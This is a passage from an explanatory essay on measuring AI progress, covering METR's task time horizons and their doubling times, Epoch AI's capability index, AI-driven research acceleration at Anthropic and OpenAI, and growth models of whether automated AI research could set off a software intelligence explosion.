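METR fits a curve to each model's results:

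chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h/t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), β averages about 0.6 on its own tasks. With that β, a model with a two-hour horizon completes four-hour tasks 35% of the time. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is only about 24 minutes.

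The horizon measures task difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less time, and it doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every such task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

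The table shows how quickly horizons have grown. The last row comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the others come from METR (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
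| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on the starting year and the set of tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and removed some faulty ones.

| Trend since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth a year, new tasks |
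|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row combines old and new estimates. The doubling time has clearly shortened, but the latest figure is uncertain because the change of tasks alone cut it by about a fifth and the new estimates include only 11 record-setting models.

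METR's measurements are particularly weak for long tasks. It had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the best models could already do most of the tasks. Lee points out that the apparent surge in early 2026 could therefore be a statistical artefact.

Errors in the human timings affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertain timings and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human timings could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling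 time wrong too.

In November 2026, METR published an update that added longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

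### Other domains

METR's comparison across domains, from July 2025, used nine existing benchmarks and a separate method for driving.

| Domain | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | About 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |

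In visual computer use, a model operates ordinary software through the screen. A 40- to 100-fold gap between this ability and programming equals five to seven doublings, or about two years of progress at four months per doubling. Part of the gap may come from clumsy tools. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

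Progress was slower in driving, where a doubling every 20 months amounts to growth of about 1.5× a year, compared with 8× for a doubling every four months. METR still found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

Some kinds of work don't fit the measure. For example, a video's length had little effect on whether a model could answer questions about it. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

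These benchmarks also don't represent work in general. METR had to estimate how long many of the tasks take people. It notes that management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, involve skills that the benchmarks mostly leave out. Researchers may also prefer to build benchmarks for abilities that are about to improve, which would make growth in general look faster than it is.

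### Success at work

Data from inside AI companies give lower horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, reports how often its agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

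METR's formula can turn these figures into rough horizons if every task in a group is treated as having the group's middle length. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Agents improved a great deal on long tasks but hardly became more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they are extrapolated well below the task lengths in the data. Researchers may also have given their agents harder work as the agents improved.

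In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes for Google's. Projections from capability indexes were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than projected. On METR's tasks, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. People who need dependable results may therefore have seen progress much slower than the benchmark trend.

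### Points, hours and the choice of scale

The ECI has risen in a straight line since September 2024, while the time horizon has risen in a steep curve. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the two graphs show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, a steady gain of 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings a year, or about sevenfold growth. The table applies this to an invented model series that starts with a horizon of one hour.

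| Year | ECI | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 164 | 7 hours |
| 2 | 178 | 48 hours |
| 3 | 192 | 340 hours |

Progress is constant in the second column and speeds up sharply in the third. Neither column measures capability itself, because no one has a unit for it. ECI intervals depend on the S-shaped function that Epoch AI chose to relate scores to capability, and Lewis notes that other functions can fit the scores just as well. Hours have a clear meaning but are an odd unit of ability. By METR's estimates, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added 6.7 hours, more than all earlier progress combined.

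A gradual acceleration can therefore disappear when progress is measured on a different scale. A sudden change in pace is harder to remove, because a smooth change of scale stretches progress just before and just after the break by the same factor. If the rate doubled at the break on one scale, it also doubled on the other.

This holds only if the scale has no sharp bends, and the time horizon seems to have some. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. For the models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

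The best models crossed this easy stretch in 2024. On METR's original tasks, the best horizon rose from 8.6 minutes in April to 30 in October, doubling about every three and a half months. It then rose to 289 minutes by November 2025, doubling every four months, whereas each doubling between GPT-2 and GPT-4 took nearly six. The easy stretch may explain much of the surge in 2024, but not why later growth was still faster than in that earlier period.

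Lewis also doubts that the ECI and the time horizon confirm each other. Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in the benchmarks can look like a change in the models. With its method, Epoch AI can tell the two apart only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. If that assumption fails, both measures could share the same error. This objection applies less to the gap between GPT-4.1 and o3, because the two models came out together.

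### Steady compute, faster progress

Training compute kept growing at about 5× a year in 2024, while growth in the supply of new chips slowed. If capability had simply followed training compute, it would have kept improving at the same pace.

The results from the Llama families roughly indicate how much this compute contributed. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured, five times the compute adds 0.27 on their scale. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 apart on that scale and 12.8 points apart on the ECI, so 0.27 is worth about 6 ECI points. Growth in training compute would then explain less than half of the 14 points a year. This estimate matches the 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, but probably partly by luck, since those models also benefited from better software.

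A large change in how developers use compute can also barely show in the total used for training. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold, the total rises by only 9%. The total excludes the compute that a model uses to reason before answering. Developers increased both from 2024 onwards, which could have sped up progress without any break in the trend for total training compute.

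The timing supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months of each other. Better training tasks or more experiments could also have contributed in the same period. A trend line shows only the combined effect of these changes, not how much each contributed or whether they worked only in combination.

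A possible second acceleration, at Anthropic, raises the same difficulty. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main result, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the ECI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It thought that Anthropic's use of AI in research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

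These results include models Anthropic has not released, which may be why progress looks steadier in the public record. Mowshowitz accepts that, based on public models alone, one could argue for a single step up with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged.

The evidence about the cause is mostly secret. Anthropic removed the majority of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Naam thinks much of the company's acceleration was catching up with the leaders. Naam also cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the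 acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

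## Growth models: could faster computation feed on itself?

If METR is right about Anthropic, AI models have begun to speed up the research that produces better models. Growth models describe what could happen once AI does all of that research. Chips would then run both the AI researchers and their experiments. The experiments lead to better software, which lets the same chips run more researchers, or more capable ones. In a software intelligence explosion, this loop keeps speeding up on roughly fixed hardware. If each round instead takes longer than the one before, the loop fizzles out.

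### Explosion and fizzle

In the standard model, the outcome depends on one number. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way to estimate it:

r = (growth rate of software efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so a tripling in a year is a growth rate of ln 3. Anson Ho of Epoch AI defines r in terms of the total research effort so far, with each doubling of that total multiplying software efficiency by 2^r. The two definitions agree when inputs grow at a steady rate.

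Suppose AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency. By the definition of r, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous one. The workforce has doubled in the meantime, so

time for a doubling = time for the previous doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before and 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, the work quadruples and the time doubles with each doubling. The table shows the time needed to reach each level of efficiency, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

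| Efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4× | 18 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| 8× | 42 | 22 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| 32× | 186 | 44 | 30 | 24 | 17 |
| 1,024× | 511 years | 148 | 60 | 38 | 20 |

With r = 2, the tenth doubling takes eight days and the formula reaches infinity after 20.5 months, so something outside the model would have to stop growth before then. With r = 0.5, progress continues but soon becomes very slow.

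In every column, each doubling takes more work than the last because ideas get harder to find. An explosion requires only that the workforce grow faster than the difficulty. Near the threshold, explosive and non-explosive growth look similar early on. Reaching 8× takes 16 months when r is 1.2 and 22 months when it is 0.8, and a modest error in measuring efficiency could hide that difference.

The model simplifies by treating software efficiency as a single quantity. The number of AI researchers that a chip can run depends on inference efficiency, but most published estimates measure training efficiency, which may improve at a different rate.

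### How much progress would survive on fixed hardware

Estimates of r depend heavily on the yearly rate of software progress. If research inputs grow 2.5× a year (an invented figure), software progress of 3× a year gives r = ln 3 / ln 2.5 = 1.2. Progress of 10× a year, Ho's best guess, gives r = 2.5. Ho reports that some published estimates of r are above 1 and others below, and that several of them used the lower rate of progress. Correcting the rate makes an explosion look more likely.

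Ho nevertheless leans against one, because some improvements save more computation in larger training runs. The transformer is the main example. Part of the measured progress in software therefore comes from building bigger clusters, and that part would end if the hardware stopped growing.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of this effect from Gundlach and colleagues' results. Between 2017 and 2025, training efficiency rose about 21,400-fold as training runs grew, but it would have risen only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that constant scale, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, which cuts r nearly in half. An estimate of 2.5 drops to 1.35, which still implies accelerating growth, while an estimate of 1.2 drops to 0.65, which implies that growth fizzles out. Even 13 months may be too optimistic,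 because almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers.

Ho's argument is weakest where it generalises from those experiments, which used tiny models and measured only pre-training loss. Better data and better reinforcement learning may not depend on scale in the same way. Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. AI systems doing research might also find methods that work well at a fixed scale, but Ho doubts that these are easy to find, since human researchers would probably have found them already.

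Davidson accepts that the effect exists but thinks it is small when companies measure progress over short periods. In a hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. To correct for the growth in compute, the company works out how well the 2026 methods perform with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that performance, the efficiency gain at fixed compute is 2.5 times. On a logarithmic scale, this is 24% less than the first figure, so r falls by 24%.

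This correction is smaller than Forethought's because the comparison starts from last year's methods. Those already include the transformer, so its growing advantage over the LSTM doesn't count as new progress.

However, Davidson is guessing how AI companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. Many public estimates compare models released years apart and could need a much larger correction. Even a 24% cut matters when r is near the threshold, because it would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9.

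Davidson's calculation also doesn't address whether researchers would have found the 2026 methods on fixed hardware. They developed those methods while compute was still growing, and Forethought argues that larger experiments make scale-dependent methods easier to discover. Testing the new methods at the old scale shows only how much they would have helped once found.

Scale-dependence could make a later explosion more likely. If larger training runs make new kinds of improvement possible, AI researchers who arrive when runs are much larger may have more to discover than today's researchers. Forethought therefore thinks scale-dependence could make an explosion either more or less likely.

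### Researchers or experiments

On fixed hardware, better software can multiply the number of automated researchers much more easily than the computing power available for their experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, so experiments already use a lot of computing power. Running automated researchers on the same chips leaves less for experiments.

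Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for combining research compute K and labour L, both measured relative to today, is

research effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The halves give the two inputs equal weight, which is an assumption. The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute does not.

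| Research labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1× | 2.8× | 4.6× |
| 100× | 1× | 6× | 35× |
| 1,000× | 1× | 10× | 330× |
| Unlimited | 1× | 32× | Unlimited |

When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of compute, but when it is below 1, compute limits how fast progress can go. The middle column corresponds to ρ = −0.2, the value that *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses to illustrate the argument, which gives a ceiling of about 30 times the current pace. That would still allow a great deal of progress in a few years. The figure also comes from applying the formula to amounts of labour far beyond anything observed.

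Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies use much more compute per employee when its relative price falls, compute and labour are good substitutes. This version of the analysis gave σ = 2.58.

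The second version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models, instead of raw compute. Each operation became cheaper, but the models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, which suggests that staff could not replace large experiments. The estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

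If the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. If it is below 1, an explosion requires each advance to make the next proportional advance easier to find. Under that condition, a constant number of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

Both estimates use 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the salaries from job advertisements and similar sources. They also assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that research compute was always a third of training compute. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that research compute was several times the compute of the final runs. An error by the same factor every year would not change σ, but a shift in the true ratio over the decade would. The second estimate is especially sensitive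 to such a shift, because a fixed ratio means that every company could always run the same number of large experiments.

The choice between the two versions depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of the full scale is reliable, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one large run, and clever researchers can learn a lot from the same chips. Methods that only help at large scale make small tests less reliable. Ho mentions Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 and has described many improvements that looked good in small tests but failed in large ones.

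### Dividing the work

Even with plenty of compute, a million AI researchers may not get results a million times as fast as one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, points out that two teams who discover the same algorithm have achieved no more than one team would have. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the problem into different tasks, work on them at the same time, and combine the results.

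Some AI research also has to happen in sequence, because the result of one experiment often determines the next. More chips let researchers run more projects at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each project.

Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. Trammell instead caps the useful research effort at any given time. Better tools and better ways of coordinating AI agents can raise the cap, and the outcome depends on how quickly they do so:

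- If the cap rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the standard model still holds.
- If it rises more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than the technology they are improving, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once, without making it accelerate indefinitely.

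If r is 2 but the cap on useful research effort doubles only every six months, then after an initial period total effort also doubles every six months, and each doubling multiplies efficiency by 2², or 4. This growth is extremely fast, but its rate stays constant, whereas the same r without a cap would lead to an explosion.

Nobody knows how quickly the cap rises, which is the main weakness of using this argument to predict a delay. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied it. AI systems doing research might coordinate much better than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share every experimental record. This could raise the cap a lot when research is automated. But copies of one model tend to share its biases, so they may explore fewer ideas than a group of people the same size.

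Some evidence comes from experiments in which many AI agents worked in parallel, which Naam reviews in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* The agents got through large numbers of problems faster, but on harder problems the benefit of adding more agents shrank quickly and may have disappeared. Studies that predict an explosion assume much larger gains. But current experiments involve far fewer agents than the millions in those forecasts, and better coordination could change the result. The introduction to Naam's essay notes that many people credit a large group of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion.

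Trammell proposes testing this directly by giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed time to make a small language model train more efficiently. The cap would be the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the cap can rise.

### What AI already adds to research

The loop can strengthen only if AI makes a real difference to research, and recent measurements suggest that its contribution is growing. In July 2026, Epoch AI published an analysis of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to write each accepted change without AI, and Epoch AI took the median estimate. The share of the contributors' working days that produced code estimated to take at least 24 hours without AI rose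 from 2.0% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8.2% a year later.

The starting figure represents only two of 101 days, and the share fell to 0.7% in the next quarter before rising. The increase since then is much better supported, as the last two quarters include more than 1,700 working days. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved. Without AI, the engineers would have written less or simpler code, and some of the extra code may not be worth much. About three quarters of working days in the latest quarter still produced less than 12 hours' worth.

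Writing code faster doesn't speed up research by the same factor. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that the company's overall progress was only 1.9 times the earlier rate. Employees may overestimate their productivity, and the model was new. But the middle column of the substitution table would also predict a gap, because 12 times the labour with the same compute gives about three times the research effort.

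METR's estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR also warned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

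METR also looked for bottlenecks. Mowshowitz quotes it as seeing no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would seriously limit progress in the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the investigation. This is the most direct evidence against an imminent compute bottleneck, but it does not test the software-only case, because Anthropic could expect more chips in that period.

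If AI speeds up only the early stages of research, such as forming hypotheses, testing becomes the bottleneck. AI research has an advantage over laboratory sciences here because many of its experiments run entirely on computers, but they still need chips and time.

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel thinks this advantage is decisive. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics and competitive programming, where a computer can check the answers and models went from poor to better than the best people within a few years. Patel estimates that an AI researcher working at ten times human speed, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. The argument is strongest for small experiments with a clear score and weaker for ideas that only a large training run can test, since a faster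 researcher does not make that run finish sooner.

### Limits on growing the hardware

Hardware has so far grown alongside software, which relieves the bottlenecks that a software-only explosion would face. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* explains that when the boom began, factories were already making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. The essay puts the growth in AI computing capacity since the beginning of 2022 at 1,000-fold, while Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3× a year implies roughly 200-fold over the same period. Either way, part of the growth came from redirecting existing factories, which the industry can do only once. After that, making more chips requires new factories.

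Data centre construction time is another constraint. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI finished its roughly 300-megawatt Colossus cluster in 122 days, but that one to two years is more typical. Very large sites, with more than a million chips and over a gigawatt of power, usually take one to three years. Meta's Hyperion, planned at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years.

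The number of chips in the largest training runs has grown 1.69× a year. If power demand grew at the same rate, a developer with a 300-megawatt site would need 1.5 gigawatts about three years later. A company therefore has to start building a site of Hyperion's size before it needs one. More efficient chips and spreading a run over several sites both help, but companies increasingly have to commit money before they know how well the current generation of models will sell.

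Training costs have risen 3.5× a year, and at that rate a $1 billion training run becomes a $150 billion run after four years. To keep this up, AI companies need revenue or investment to grow nearly as fast. If spending levelled off, training compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, recently about 1.5× a year, instead of 5×.

Money can't remove every limit on the speed of a single training run. The chips have to exchange results many times during each step, and the next step can't start until those exchanges are finished. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a step takes 2 seconds of calculation on 5,000 chips, plus 0.1 seconds of waiting for data, and that adding chips doesn't shorten the wait.

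| Chips | Calculation | Waiting | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 1× |
| 50,000 | 0.2 s | 0.1 s | 7× |
| 500,000 | 0.02 s | 0.1 s | 17.5× |
| Unlimited | 0 s | 0.1 s | 21× |

With 500,000 chips, the machines spend most of their time waiting. Engineers can overlap some of the data exchange with calculation, but signals still take time to cross a building, and in a larger cluster they usually travel farther and pass through more switches. Bigger batches reduce the number of steps, and therefore of exchanges, until the extra data in each batch stops helping. Kaplan and colleagues measured this trade-off.

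In the simulation with r = 2, the tenth doubling takes eight days, so any improvement that requires a new month-long training run could not arrive on schedule. Better software could shorten the run, but it would have to reduce the number of consecutive steps as well as the total number of operations. Improvements to inference could spread faster because developers can often apply them to an existing model.

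### Forecasts

Ho gives about a 15% chance that automated AI research would bring five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, or nearly 17 doublings. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. Naam cites, among other reasons, diminishing returns to research and OpenAI's data on how rarely its agents complete longer research tasks. The economists Garicano and Imas also conclude, from a model fitted to research spending, that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. But the simulation shows that this alone does not rule out an explosion.

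Current measurements of the feedback loop are taken while people still direct the research. If the remaining human work limits the loop, automating that work could strengthen the loop abruptly, and estimates made before full automation would be too low. Forecasters have also underestimated recent progress. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

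Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz also cites, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such extrapolations assume that the last parts of the work will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. OpenAI's target for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning is March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

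Two founders of DeepMind expect general systems on a similar timescale. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. The following month, according to Digg, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Both know their company's unreleased work, which makes their views informative, but they also have a stake in its success. Their forecasts concern when AI will reach a certain level. Steady progress could reach that level by those dates without an explosion, and an explosion could still follow later.

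Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. A model that writes excellent software may therefore change a hospital or a court only slowly, because staff have to reorganise their work around it and somebody has to answer for its mistakes.

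Parts of an economy can change suddenly even when the whole changes slowly. On Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines, where productivity rose quickly once a technology became worth adopting for a given use, and the gain was complete fairly soon. Steady improvement in AI could push one occupation after another past that point. For the workers and companies involved, the change would be abrupt, even if neither the ECI nor economic growth showed a break.
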